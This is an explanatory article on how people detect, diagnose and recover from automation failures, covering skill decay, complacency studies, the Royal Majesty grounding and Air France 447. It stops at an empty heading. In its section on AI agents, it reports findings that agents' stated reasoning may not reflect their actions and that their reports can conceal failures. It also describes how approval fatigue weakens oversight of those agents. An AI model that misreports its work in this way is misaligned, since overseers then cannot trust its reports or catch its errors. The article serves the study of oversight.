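# Human recovery from automation failures and the decay of unused operator skills

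## What a person must do when an automated system fails

Human recovery from automation failure is the work a person does when a machine stops running a process or runs it wrongly. Someone has to notice the failure, find out what is wrong, act in time and then restore normal operation. Pilots do this when an autopilot disconnects, as do reactor crews, drivers of partly automated cars, electricity dispatchers, nurses with infusion pumps, and engineers whose software agents have changed the wrong files. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have worried for more than forty years that automation takes away the practice this work depends on.

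The operator is the person responsible for supervising an automated system and acting when it fails. The word once meant someone who worked the controls, but the job has changed, as it has on Norwegian car ferries. In *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2022) interviewed five navigators on two ferries that cross the water, and in one case also dock, at the press of a few buttons. The navigators held the country's highest deck licence and were still responsible for the ship and its passengers. Two called their role "backup", and the others described much the same position.

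An operator can face three kinds of automation failure. The automation stops, acts wrongly with a warning, or acts wrongly without one. A household thermostat can fail in all three ways. Its display can go blank and the radiators go cold. The boiler can run without stopping while the display flashes a sensor fault. Or a thermostat hanging in a draught can read 15 degrees in a room that is at 25 and keep heating while its display looks normal.

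Road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* showed that some driver-assistance systems can switch off suddenly in sharp curves, and that some miss stationary obstacles and so never prompt the driver to take over. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) call any failure without an explicit alert a "silent failure" in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*. In one of their examples, a car loses track of a lane boundary and starts to follow another road marking.

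Engineers often sort failures by origin. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) summarise a taxonomy by Skraaning and Jamieson that separates the isolated failure of a component, a fault in the interaction of several components, and a breakdown between the automation and its users. Designers need these distinctions, but an operator may be unable to tell a dead sensor from a badly written rule, and a thermostat in a draught can fail to do its job without being broken. Van Paassen and colleagues therefore count a device as failed if it is faulty or if it works but does not do its intended job. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, extends the analysis to the whole arrangement of people and machines in which the failure happens.

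### Four steps against a clock

Recovery is a sequence of detection, diagnosis, intervention and state restoration. In detection, the operator notices that something is wrong now and so has a reason to stop relying on the machine. In diagnosis, the operator works out enough about the fault to choose an action. A pilot who disconnects a misbehaving autopilot, for example, only needs to know that the autopilot is the problem and can leave the failed circuit to the mechanics. Intervention is the action itself, such as taking the controls, switching to a simpler mode or shutting the process down. If it works, it produces a safe state, in which people can leave the system without harm while they work out what to do.

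In state restoration, the person then returns the system, and anything it has changed, to a known, sound condition so that normal work can resume. This is trivial for a thermostat, but it may be most of the work after a software agent has spent an hour editing customer records, because stopping the agent doesn't correct the records it got wrong.

The *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a method for analysing human reliability from the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), divides an action slightly differently, into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. Understanding and decision-making together correspond roughly to diagnosis as defined here. None of the five corresponds to restoration.

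The first three steps have a deadline:

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to intervene < time available before harm

Restoration stays out of the sum. Once the system is in a safe state, restoration can take days.

Mole and colleagues measured the two sides of this inequality in a driving simulator. The car steered itself round a bend with an 80-metre radius until the experimenters added a constant error to its turning. They classed each failure by how long the car would take to leave the lane if the driver did nothing, which was 4.7 seconds in one condition. In that condition, a driver who took over after 1.5 seconds would have 3.2 seconds left to steer back. Earlier laboratory studies that they review found that drivers reacted in about one to two seconds when the need to steer was urgent and obvious, but that their steering could take considerably longer to settle, so reaction time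 alone understates the time a driver needs to recover. The statistical model they fitted to their results predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

Nuclear regulators apply the same inequality in their reviews. The NRC's *Item B-17* dates from 1978, when existing reactor designs already relied on operators to act in certain emergencies. It was meant to set a time criterion for deciding when the plant had to act automatically. In later guidance on reactor designs that rely on manual action, the NRC (2016) asks applicants to time their crews in a full simulator. Each crew's time plus a margin must be less than the time available, so a good average is not enough. If the crews cannot meet this limit, the applicant has to change the design strategy and should consider automating the action.

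In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) argued that manual shut-down is usable if the process can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If failures develop within a few seconds and without warning, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

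### Why one weak step matters so much

Some invented figures show how the steps combine. Suppose that operators succeed at detection with probability 0.95, at diagnosis with 0.90, at intervention with 0.90 and at restoration with 0.95. If the steps are independent, the whole recovery succeeds with probability

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.73

Every step looks respectable, and more than a quarter of the recoveries still fail. Now let diagnosis alone fall to 0.60:

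0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.49

Three sound steps out of four leave the operator with worse than even odds.

Independence here means that success at one step does not change the probability of success at another. Without that assumption, the four rates determine only a range for the overall success rate. In the first case, it ranges from 0.70, if lapses at different steps never occur on the same occasion, to 0.90, if they overlap as much as possible. In the second case, it ranges from 0.40 to 0.60.

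The steps in a real recovery are not independent. A minute lost in detecting the failure leaves one minute less to diagnose it, and a wrong diagnosis tends to produce the wrong intervention, however skilfully the operator carries it out. A single fault can also make several steps harder at once, and then the success rates that testers measured under calm conditions no longer apply.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after a faulty sensor set off MCAS, an automatic system that pushed the nose down to correct for a stall that was not happening. Designers and test pilots had expected crews to handle an MCAS failure with an existing checklist for "runaway trim", in which the surface that balances the aircraft moves when it should not. But as van Paassen and colleagues point out, the instrument fault behind the MCAS failure also produced many alarms and false readings, so the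 pilots were already trying to diagnose many problems when MCAS began to act. A test in which only MCAS failed would have overstated the pilots' chances of recovering.

Human reliability analysts know about this difficulty. In IDHEAS-G, another NRC method, they estimate the probabilities of individual errors, then do a dependency analysis as part of a separate final stage.

### Bainbridge's argument

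The chain shows what a weak step costs. Bainbridge's paper gives a reason to expect that automation itself will weaken some of the steps, and her reasoning comes apart into four premises:

1. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest. In practice the operator monitors the automation and takes over (or calls someone who can) when it fails.
2. Taking over needs skill. The operator must be able to stabilise the process by hand and, to find the fault, must know how the process behaves.
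3. People keep such skills by using them.
4. Automation, as long as it works, removes the occasions for using them.

A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be inexperienced by the time the system fails. A failure is also likely to be hard for a beginner to handle, because something is wrong with the process and it needs unusual actions. Bainbridge argues that the operator should then be more skilled than average and have a lighter workload.

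Her points about manual control and about diagnostic knowledge rest on different mechanisms. Manual control depends on knowing how much to adjust and when. An experienced process operator can bring a plant to a new output level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Operators lose this sense of amount and timing when they don't use it. An operator who is out of practice may set the process swinging, and must then wait to see the result of each action, where an expert would have anticipated it. The operator also cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from the attempt to correct it. Losing manual skill therefore makes diagnosis harder too, which is one more reason to distrust the independent chain.

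Diagnostic knowledge lets an operator invent a strategy for a situation that no procedure covers. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve such knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and acquire it only by using it and seeing whether it worked. They will mostly not retain classroom theory taught without practical exercises. She added that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. An ordinary refresher course would not solve this second problem, because the later operators would never have learned the skills in the first place.

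The argument's first two premises describe a way of designing systems, and the Norwegian ferries fit that description closely. The third is an empirical claim about memory and movement, but the paper gives no rates of decay. As evidence that knowledge decays, Bainbridge only asks readers to think of a subject they once passed an exam in and have not thought about since. The practical implications depend on how quickly skills decay and which decay most.

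She named some exceptions to the fourth premise. Where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of practice during ordinary work. She also knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. Her argument therefore applies most strongly to systems that rarely need human intervention, and she concluded that these may require the greatest investment in training.

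Bainbridge wrote about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers on human-automation interaction to see what applies to office work. They concluded that successful automation can lead people to rely on the system and lose their knowledge of the process through inactivity. The papers all came from one journal, *Human Factors*, and the researchers note that this literature deals mostly with physical control tasks, often in emergencies. The claim is a reasonable hypothesis for office work, but it still needs testing there.

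### Three causes of a poor recovery

Operators sometimes recover badly because automation has eroded their skill. But two other faults can cause the same result in someone whose skill is intact, and they call for different remedies.

When automation fails, an operator may be out of the loop, which means lacking current awareness of a process because the automation has been controlling it. Researchers call this awareness situation awareness. Bainbridge's discussion of "working storage", the picture of the process that a controller keeps in mind, applies here because the picture takes time to build. She noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must take over from automation at once doesn't have that time, however expert he or she may be.

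Operators can also trust the machine too much. They may become complacent, checking the system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant, or show automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines this bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even in the face of contradictory information. Veitch and colleagues report that American accident investigators linked a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot partly to poor monitoring of the driver's engagement, which had encouraged complacency and inattention. That finding does not imply that the driver had lost the skill to brake.

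Asking what would have fixed the operator's performance helps to tell apart the causes of a failed recovery. For example, a ferry that is docking itself might come in at a bad angle, and the navigator might fail to save the approach.

| What would have been enough | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A warning: "the docking system is off course, check it" | Too much trust in the machine |
| A one-minute briefing on wind, speed, position and what the system has been doing | Out of the loop at this moment |
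| Only retraining in docking by hand | Lost skill |

The order matters, because a briefing contains a warning. If a warning alone would have been enough, the navigator understood the situation and had the skill, but was not checking. If a warning would have left the navigator alert but confused, and a briefing would have cleared up the confusion, the navigator lacked current awareness. A navigator who is alert and fully informed and still hits the quay needs practice. The test can mislead in the first row, since a warning would also have helped a navigator who was tired or whose instruments showed nothing wrong. The three faults can also occur together, since a person who trusts the machine looks at it less and so loses track of the situation.

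After an accident the test is only a thought experiment, but in a laboratory researchers can create one fault without the others. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* describes an experiment in which participants ran a simulated process with a diagnostic aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then failed without warning. For one group the aid disappeared, and for another it gave a wrong answer. Both groups became slower and less accurate, but accuracy fell far more in the group given the wrong answer. Several trials are hardly enough for anyone to lose a skill, so the damage suggests misplaced reliance on the aid.

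Air France flight 447 is harder to classify as a case of skill decay or missing training. In 2009 the airliner's automatic flight system detected faulty airspeed readings and handed control to the crew, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic. Veitch and colleagues cite the crash as a case of skill degradation through automation. But the passage they quote from the accident report describes a lack of any training in manual handling at high altitude, and pilots cannot lose a skill they were never taught. The test would give the result "only training" in either case, so distinguishing decay from a gap that was there from the start requires a record of what the crew could once do.

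## Detecting that the system is misbehaving

When the automation on flight 447 stopped, it returned control to the crew, so they did not have to discover that it had stopped. When automation fails silently, the operator has to judge whether a fluctuation in the readings indicates a fault, because readings also fluctuate when the system is working normally.

Psychologists analyse judgements of this kind with signal detection theory. A hit is a failure that the operator reports, and a miss is one that the operator lets pass. A false alarm is a report when nothing is wrong. How often each occurs depends on two things. Sensitivity is how well the operator can tell a failing system from a sound one, and the threshold is how much evidence he or she wants before speaking up. Lowering the threshold brings more hits and more false alarms together. In the standard model, the evidence from sound systems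 and from failing ones forms two overlapping bell curves, and sensitivity is the distance between their peaks:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. A hit rate of 90% with a false-alarm rate of 5% gives 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9.

Sensitivity and threshold help separate lost skill from misplaced trust. An operator who has forgotten what a healthy process looks like loses sensitivity, and catches fewer failures without raising fewer false alarms. An operator who still has the skill but trusts the machine too much has a higher threshold, and so catches fewer failures and also raises fewer false alarms.

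### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that a failure is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and that an alarm has the rates just given. In 100,000 checks there are 100 failures, of which the alarm catches 90. There are also 99,900 checks with nothing wrong, and 5% of those produce 4,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

This detector catches nine failures in ten, but it gives about 55 false alarms for each real one because failures are rare. The same calculation applies whether the alarm is a buzzer or the operator's own hunch.

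If looking into an alarm takes two minutes, the operator spends nearly two hours on alarms for every failure found. If the only response is expensive, such as shutting down a production line, acting on the alarm alone is worthwhile only when a missed failure costs more than 55 times as much as a needless shutdown. Operators learn these odds from experience, so it is not surprising if they respond slowly or switch the alarm off. But an operator who ignores every alarm also misses the 90 real ones.

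Designers can raise the threshold or try to build a more sensitive detector:

| Detector | Sensitivity (d′) | Hits | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.9 | 90% | 5% | 1.8% |
| Higher threshold | 2.9 | 43% | 0.1% | 30% |
| Higher sensitivity | 4.4 | 90% | 0.1% | 47% |

Even the much better detector in the last row is wrong more often than right when it sounds.

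A second sign helps more if it is independent of the first. With the original rates, an alarm is 18 times as likely in a failing system as in a working one (0.90 / 0.05). One alarm raises the chance of a failure from 0.1% to 1.8%, two independent alarms raise it to about 24%, and three to about 85%. An operator who dismisses each sign on its own as a probable false alarm can miss a failure that the signs together make very likely.

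### Watching a machine that usually works

If Bainbridge is right, people will monitor reliable automation badly. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this in two experiments with 40 people, who completed four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any faults the routine missed.

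An earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes one such experiment with 24 adults. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a pointer on one of four gauges drifted from its normal position. For some participants, the automated routine caught the same number of these faults in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. Participants had ten seconds to notice a fault that the routine had missed. The alternating-reliability group was soon catching more than 80% of these, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. The experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then improved, but still did not catch up with the other group.

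In the 1993 paper, the difference between the groups appeared after about 20 minutes. It disappeared when participants had only the gauges to watch, and they then detected faults very efficiently. So participants had missed faults because they were looking elsewhere, not because the display lacked information or they couldn't read it.

Real operators rarely see 16 faults in ten minutes. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had people monitor for a single failure in a half-hour session. People with other tasks were more likely to miss it than people who only monitored the gauges, and they missed it more often when it occurred late in the session.

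Around 1980, Wickens and Kessel compared people who steered a simulated system by hand with people who watched an autopilot steer it. When the researchers changed how the system responded, the people steering noticed sooner. They could feel the system respond differently to their movements, while the watchers could only see the display. In a follow-up, people who had first learned by steering were better monitors than people who had only monitored. This is direct evidence that some of the ability to detect failures comes from doing the task by hand.

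Researchers usually explain missed failures by complacency or automation bias. Automation bias produces errors of omission, when the machine gives no prompt and the operator does nothing, and errors of commission, when the operator follows a wrong prompt. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both problems depend on attention and affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. If that is right, a refresher course aimed at skill will leave much of the detection problem unsolved.

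A serious objection to calling all this complacency is that attention is limited, and a gauge that fails once in ten years doesn't need checking every minute. Someone who checks it rarely may be using their attention well and will still occasionally miss a failure, so a missed failure alone does not prove complacency. The objection applies to the laboratory results because the experimenters in the 1992 study told participants to focus on the other two tasks, although they also told them to supervise the automation.

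One result from that study, however, suggests that people did not allocate their attention sensibly. People whose routine missed seven faults per block had far more reason to check than people whose routine missed two, yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they detected the misses. But the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference.

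### Failures that the automation covers up

An autopilot compares the aircraft's actual path with the intended one and corrects any difference. If an engine slowly weakens, the autopilot corrects a little more each minute. The aircraft keeps flying straight, so the pilots don't see it veer off course, which is the symptom they would notice most readily. Eventually the autopilot can correct no further, and the crew must suddenly handle the whole problem.

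An autopilot can hide a fault by compensating for it. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Norman (1989) describes how a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in its outer right engine in 1985 while the autopilot held the aircraft steady. When the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. In another case, the captain saw that the control wheel was cocked to the right only after the flight engineer noticed that one fuel tank was emptying when it should not have been. The autopilot had been keeping the aircraft balanced as it lost fuel from one wing.

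Norman imagines that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead. The first officer would soon have mentioned that the aircraft needed more and more correction, and someone would have wondered why. To the captain, both arrangements are automation, because someone or something else is flying. Norman therefore blames poor feedback rather than the amount of automation. He thought the machines of the time were intelligent enough to take over the work but not to give adequate feedback about it, and that they should be made either simpler or more intelligent.

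Norman's third case involves no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, and possibly died, during the approach. The first officer got no answer to his callouts, but this captain hardly ever answered. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains feigned subtle incapacitation, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Norman uses the case to show that silence can put people out of the loop even without automation. It also shows that having a human colleague does not guarantee the helpful conversation in his thought experiment.

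Norman acknowledged that the information was in the cockpit all along, because the autopilot physically turned the wheel. In an informal simulator replay of the fuel leak, the flight engineer also overlooked the wheel, even though he had read the accident report. Feedback therefore has to be noticeable as well as present, and Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to build a machine that could achieve this in general without annoying the operator. A message such as "correcting more than usual" also needs a threshold, and when failures are rare, most such messages will be false alarms. Still, his diagnosis fits the cases of hidden compensation very well. It fits the gauge experiments less well, since people there missed faults that were plainly displayed. Veitch and colleagues similarly recommended, based on their ferry interviews, that designers make the automation's activity more visible.

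### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. The next night it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket with 1,509 people aboard, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The official account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator.

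About 52 minutes after departure, the cable between the satellite-navigation (GPS) antenna and its receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and compass heading without accounting for wind or current. It signaled the change with a one-second chirp and two small abbreviations, SOL and DR, on a screen in the chart room behind the bridge console. The installer had not connected the external alarm that the receiver could have triggered. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions as if they came from satellites, because its makers had not programmed it to read the receiver's signal that the data were invalid. Wind and sea pushed the ship steadily to the west-southwest for more than 34 hours.

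The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data, which sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the position the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. But once the GPS receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed log, so the two positions were almost identical and the alarm did not sound.

The officers' own check had the same flaw, because the coordinates they plotted on a paper chart every hour came from the GPS screen. They apparently never took in the letters beside the numbers. A second navigation receiver, Loran-C, which used radio stations on land, was working. The chief officer and the navigator said they compared it with the GPS from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was making the deliberate cross-check that would have exposed the error. The depth alarm was also useless because it was still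 at its harbour setting of zero. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it might have warned the bridge up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

As the ship neared land, the outside world began to contradict the display:

- Around 19:00 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck some 17 miles to the west. He could not confirm it by eye because of glare from the sunset.
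- The second officer, on the next watch, never saw the second buoy. He told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".
- Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing.

Each of these signs has an innocent explanation on its own, and the second officer suggested that perhaps the radar had not reflected the buoy. Together they should have outweighed the map on the console. In the invented example above, three independent signs raised the probability of a malfunction from one in a thousand to 85%. But the officers were "sailing the map display", as the investigators put it, and judged each sign by whether it fitted the map.

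The officers were checking too little by any reasonable standard, although the objection about rational attention has some merit here. The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the investigators thought that the officers may have considered a second source unnecessary. But if comparing the two receivers takes a minute of an officer's time, worth a dollar, the check is worth making as long as it has better than one chance in seven million of preventing the grounding and its $7 million loss.

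Skill decay explains little of this. The second officer had held a licensed post at sea since 1984 and joined his first ship with an integrated bridge less than six weeks before the accident. When the master ran to the bridge and set a radar to a longer range, he saw at once that Nantucket was less than 10 miles away. By the test in the previous section, a warning would probably have been enough. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automation first among the probable causes. It also blamed the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and its operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs.

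### What practice can and cannot supply

Detecting misbehaviour is partly a practised skill. An operator has to know what normal looks like, where to look for confirmation, and when a small oddity deserves doubt. The Wickens and Kessel experiments suggest that controlling the process by hand is a good way to learn what normal looks like. Mariners learned the other two skills long before GPS, because good seamanship meant identifying buoys by eye and never relying on one source for a position. These habits can weaken without use, and the second officer's watch shows that a trained person can also fail to use them.

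Practice can also mislead operators. The Royal Majesty's officers had often seen a GPS problem they called "chopping", in which the radar map jumped about and the position alarm usually sounded. They had learned to recognise that failure, so when the GPS failed in a different way, the steady map and silent alarm reassured them.

Practice could not have enabled operators to hear a one-second chirp from another room, or made an alarm independent of the instrument it was checking. Nor can it double the number of gauges a person can watch while steering. Designers and managers have to address these problems by providing alarms that persist until someone responds, independent sensors, and a workload that leaves time to check the gauges.

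### When the system is an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current designs make such agents very hard to supervise. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and some of its evidence on inattention comes from users' own reports. Those reports show that users see inattention as a real problem, but they can't be used to calculate a hit rate. Measuring one requires planting known failures in an agent's work and counting how many the overseers catch, as Parasuraman did with his gauges.

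The most obvious difference is that an agent can act faster than a person can review its actions. Suppose an agent acts every 5 seconds and a person needs 30 seconds to review an action properly. The person can review only one action in six. Even if they spot 90% of the bad actions they review, they catch only 15% of all bad actions, and more skill can raise that to 17% at most. Designers often respond by having the agent pause for permission. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a user who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and has little reason to read the next request. Mitchell and colleagues call the result "approval fatigue". In one study they cite, experienced developers saved effort by treating a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and by assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

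The agent also comments on its work as it goes, which in one respect is what Norman wanted. But it produces more commentary than most people can read, and Mitchell and colleagues cite findings that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions and that its reports can conceal failures. If an agent reports success about as often when it has failed as when it has succeeded, those reports are no evidence that it succeeded. They resemble the Royal Majesty's position alarm, which compared one dead-reckoning estimate with another. An independent check, like the ship's Loran-C receiver, would have to use something the agent does not write, such as a log kept by another program or a direct look at the files it was supposed to change.

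## Working out what has gone wrong

A ship's officer who notices that two navigation receivers disagree has detected a problem but doesn't yet know which receiver is wrong. Diagnosis means choosing between the possible explanations, and how sure the operator has to be depends on the actions available. A reactor crew that would shut down for either a leaking valve or a broken gauge can find out later which it was, but if one explanation requires more cooling and the other less, the crew has to choose between them before acting.

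A sign helps to separate explanation A from explanation B only if it is more likely under one of them:

odds of A over B after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if A ÷ chance of the sign if B)

Suppose a self-steering car drifts towards the edge of the road, and the driver thinks a failed camera and a strong crosswind are equally likely causes. More drifting doesn't change the odds, because both causes produce it. But if the lane markings vanish from the dashboard display in 80% of camera failures and only 10% of crosswinds, their disappearance makes a camera failure eight times as likely as a crosswind. An operator can therefore see many alarms and get no closer to a diagnosis if the possible causes all produce the same alarms. The operator also has to know the system well enough to estimate how likely each sign is under each cause.

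### Being wrong about what the machine is doing

People get this knowledge from a mental model, a working idea of how a system behaves. For example, setting a thermostat higher makes a simple on-off boiler run for longer, but doesn't warm the room faster. Many people believe it does. If the room is slow to warm, someone with this wrong model will turn the dial up again when they should suspect the boiler.

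An operator can also be wrong about which mode a machine is in, even if they understand every mode. Researchers call this mode confusion, and it is a particular risk when the automation changes mode by itself. One example from HindSight (2024), an air-safety magazine, is "altitude capture", when an autopilot goes from climbing to levelling off at the assigned height. Airlines put great effort into teaching pilots these sequences, but HindSight acknowledges that pilots' supervision of the automation still sometimes fails.

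On some Airbus airliners, pilots use the same knob to set either an angle of descent or a rate of descent. A pilot might dial in "33" for an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at 150 knots means losing about 880 feet a minute. If the autopilot is in the other mode, the aircraft descends at 3,300 feet a minute, nearly four times as fast. Investigators considered such a mix-up one of the likelier explanations for the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992, which killed 87 people. The mix-up can happen when the autopilot is working properly, so looking for a fault won't reveal it.

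### Situation awareness and how to measure it

Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, divided situation awareness into three levels, which are listed in slides from her company, SA Technologies, as perception, comprehension and projection. For example, a nurse sees that an infusion pump is delivering 50 millilitres an hour (perception), understands that this is ten times the prescribed rate (comprehension), and expects the patient's blood pressure to fall within minutes (projection). Diagnosis depends most directly on comprehension. The slides show decisions and actions as separate stages after awareness, so a nurse could understand all this and still press the wrong button.

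Endsley also devised a way to measure awareness. Experimenters stop a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blank the displays, and ask questions such as "What is your altitude?" or "Which of these aircraft will come too close to another?" The computer records the true state, so the experimenters can mark the answers right or wrong without asking whether the participant felt aware. They can also score each level of awareness separately.

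One weakness of the method is that it tests memory, and a pilot who can find the altitude with a glance may see no reason to remember it. Other researchers therefore leave the displays on and time the answers. Both methods require someone to decide beforehand which facts matter. Nobody can freeze a real accident to question the crew, so any claim about what they were aware of is an inference from what they said and did.

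### The navigation experiment

Endsley and Kiris (1995) used this method to study what happens when an automated adviser fails, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions under one of five arrangements:

- They decided alone.
- An expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, recommended a choice and they decided.
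- The system chose, and acted if they agreed.
- The system chose, and acted unless they vetoed it.
- The system chose and acted by itself.

The expert system then failed and everyone had to decide unaided. People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked by hand, and partial automation slowed people less. The awareness scores followed a similar pattern, but only at level 2. People working with automation could report the basic data about as well as the others, but they understood less of what the data meant for the task.

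These participants had looked at the information, unlike those in the gauge experiments, who missed faults because they were looking elsewhere. Endsley and Kiris thought their poorer understanding most likely came from a shift from active to passive processing, since people who only watch decisions being made have less need to work out what the information implies. The experiment was far too short for anyone to lose a skill, so it is good evidence that being out of the loop can slow recovery without any skill decay. It doesn't prove that poor comprehension caused the delay, because the way the work was arranged could have affected both.

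A person's awareness of a situation and ability to recover from an automation failure don't always rise and fall together. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people run a simulated control task in which the automation sometimes failed. People recovered worse if the machine had been carrying out the actions for them. But their awareness was higher when the machine had been choosing among the options, possibly because this left them more time to look around. A later meta-analysis of 18 experiments, though, found that both awareness and recovery tended to fall as automation did more.

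*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity" as a loss of both situation awareness and manual skill. The term combines two problems with different remedies, since a briefing might restore situation awareness but lost manual skill needs retraining.

### Air France 447

The loss of Air France flight 447 shows how quickly a failed diagnosis can become fatal. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air-accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the accident almost second by second from the flight recorders. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night with 228 people aboard. The captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in charge. About eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which help measure airspeed.

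| Time since autopilot disconnected | The aircraft | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The autopilot disconnects at 35,000 feet. The flight controls drop to a mode without stall protection. | The pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up sharply. |
| 5–8 seconds | The stall warning sounds twice, briefly. | The other copilot asks, "What is that?" |
| 11 seconds | The airspeed displays are wrong and the nose is still rising. | The other copilot says, "we've lost the speeds". Nobody calls for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. |
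| By 31 seconds | The aircraft has climbed to about 37,000 feet. The left airspeed display recovers. | The other copilot has noticed the climb and asked for a descent. The pilot flying lowers the nose, but not enough. |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. | The pilot flying selects full thrust and raises the nose. Neither copilot mentions the warning. |
| About 1 minute | The aircraft peaks near 38,000 feet. All three airspeed displays agree again. | The pilot flying keeps pulling the nose up. |
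| 1 minute 37 seconds | The aircraft is back at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute. | The captain returns. The copilots tell him they have lost control. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea. | Nobody has identified the stall. |

The crew had much less than four minutes to make a correct diagnosis that would have helped. They had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, and the investigators thought it was doubtless too late by the time the captain came back.

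The copilots were partly right about their first problem, since both said within seconds that they had lost reliable airspeed. They needed to know little more, because the aircraft's height would have changed little if the pilot flying had not touched the controls, according to BEA's simulation. But they never diagnosed the stall that followed from his inputs. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose.

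The investigators thought he may have feared the opposite danger, flying too fast. He could hear loud air noise and feel the aircraft shaking, and an arrow on his display suggested at one point that it was accelerating. He later said he had the impression of speed, and he tried to extend the speedbrakes. He needed to tell overspeed from a stall because the remedy for overspeed is to slow down, perhaps by raising the nose, and raising the nose makes a stall worse.

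The crew could have used the shaking to tell a stall from overspeed. On the A330, this "buffet" occurs only as the aircraft approaches a stall, but the copilots' theoretical training and some documents also linked it with overspeed. A pilot who knew how the A330 behaved could treat the shaking as nearly conclusive evidence of an approaching stall, but it would barely shift the odds for one who had learned that it went with either danger.

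Mode confusion probably made things worse. The flight director, a pair of bars that guides the pilot's steering, disappeared and came back several times. Before the failure it had been set to hold the cruising height, but it came back set to climb, at one stage by 1,400 feet a minute. Nobody called out the change, and the BEA thought the pilot flying may have followed the bars believing they would keep him level. He may also not have realised that stall protection was lost. In the normal mode the flight computers prevent a stall, so a pilot who thinks that mode is active has a reason to dismiss a stall warning.

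The stall warning then became misleading. The computers reject data on the angle of the wing when the measured airspeed falls below 60 knots, and without those data the warning stops. It therefore went silent deep in the stall and started again when the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. At least twice he responded to the warning by pulling up, and it stopped.

### What the investigators blamed

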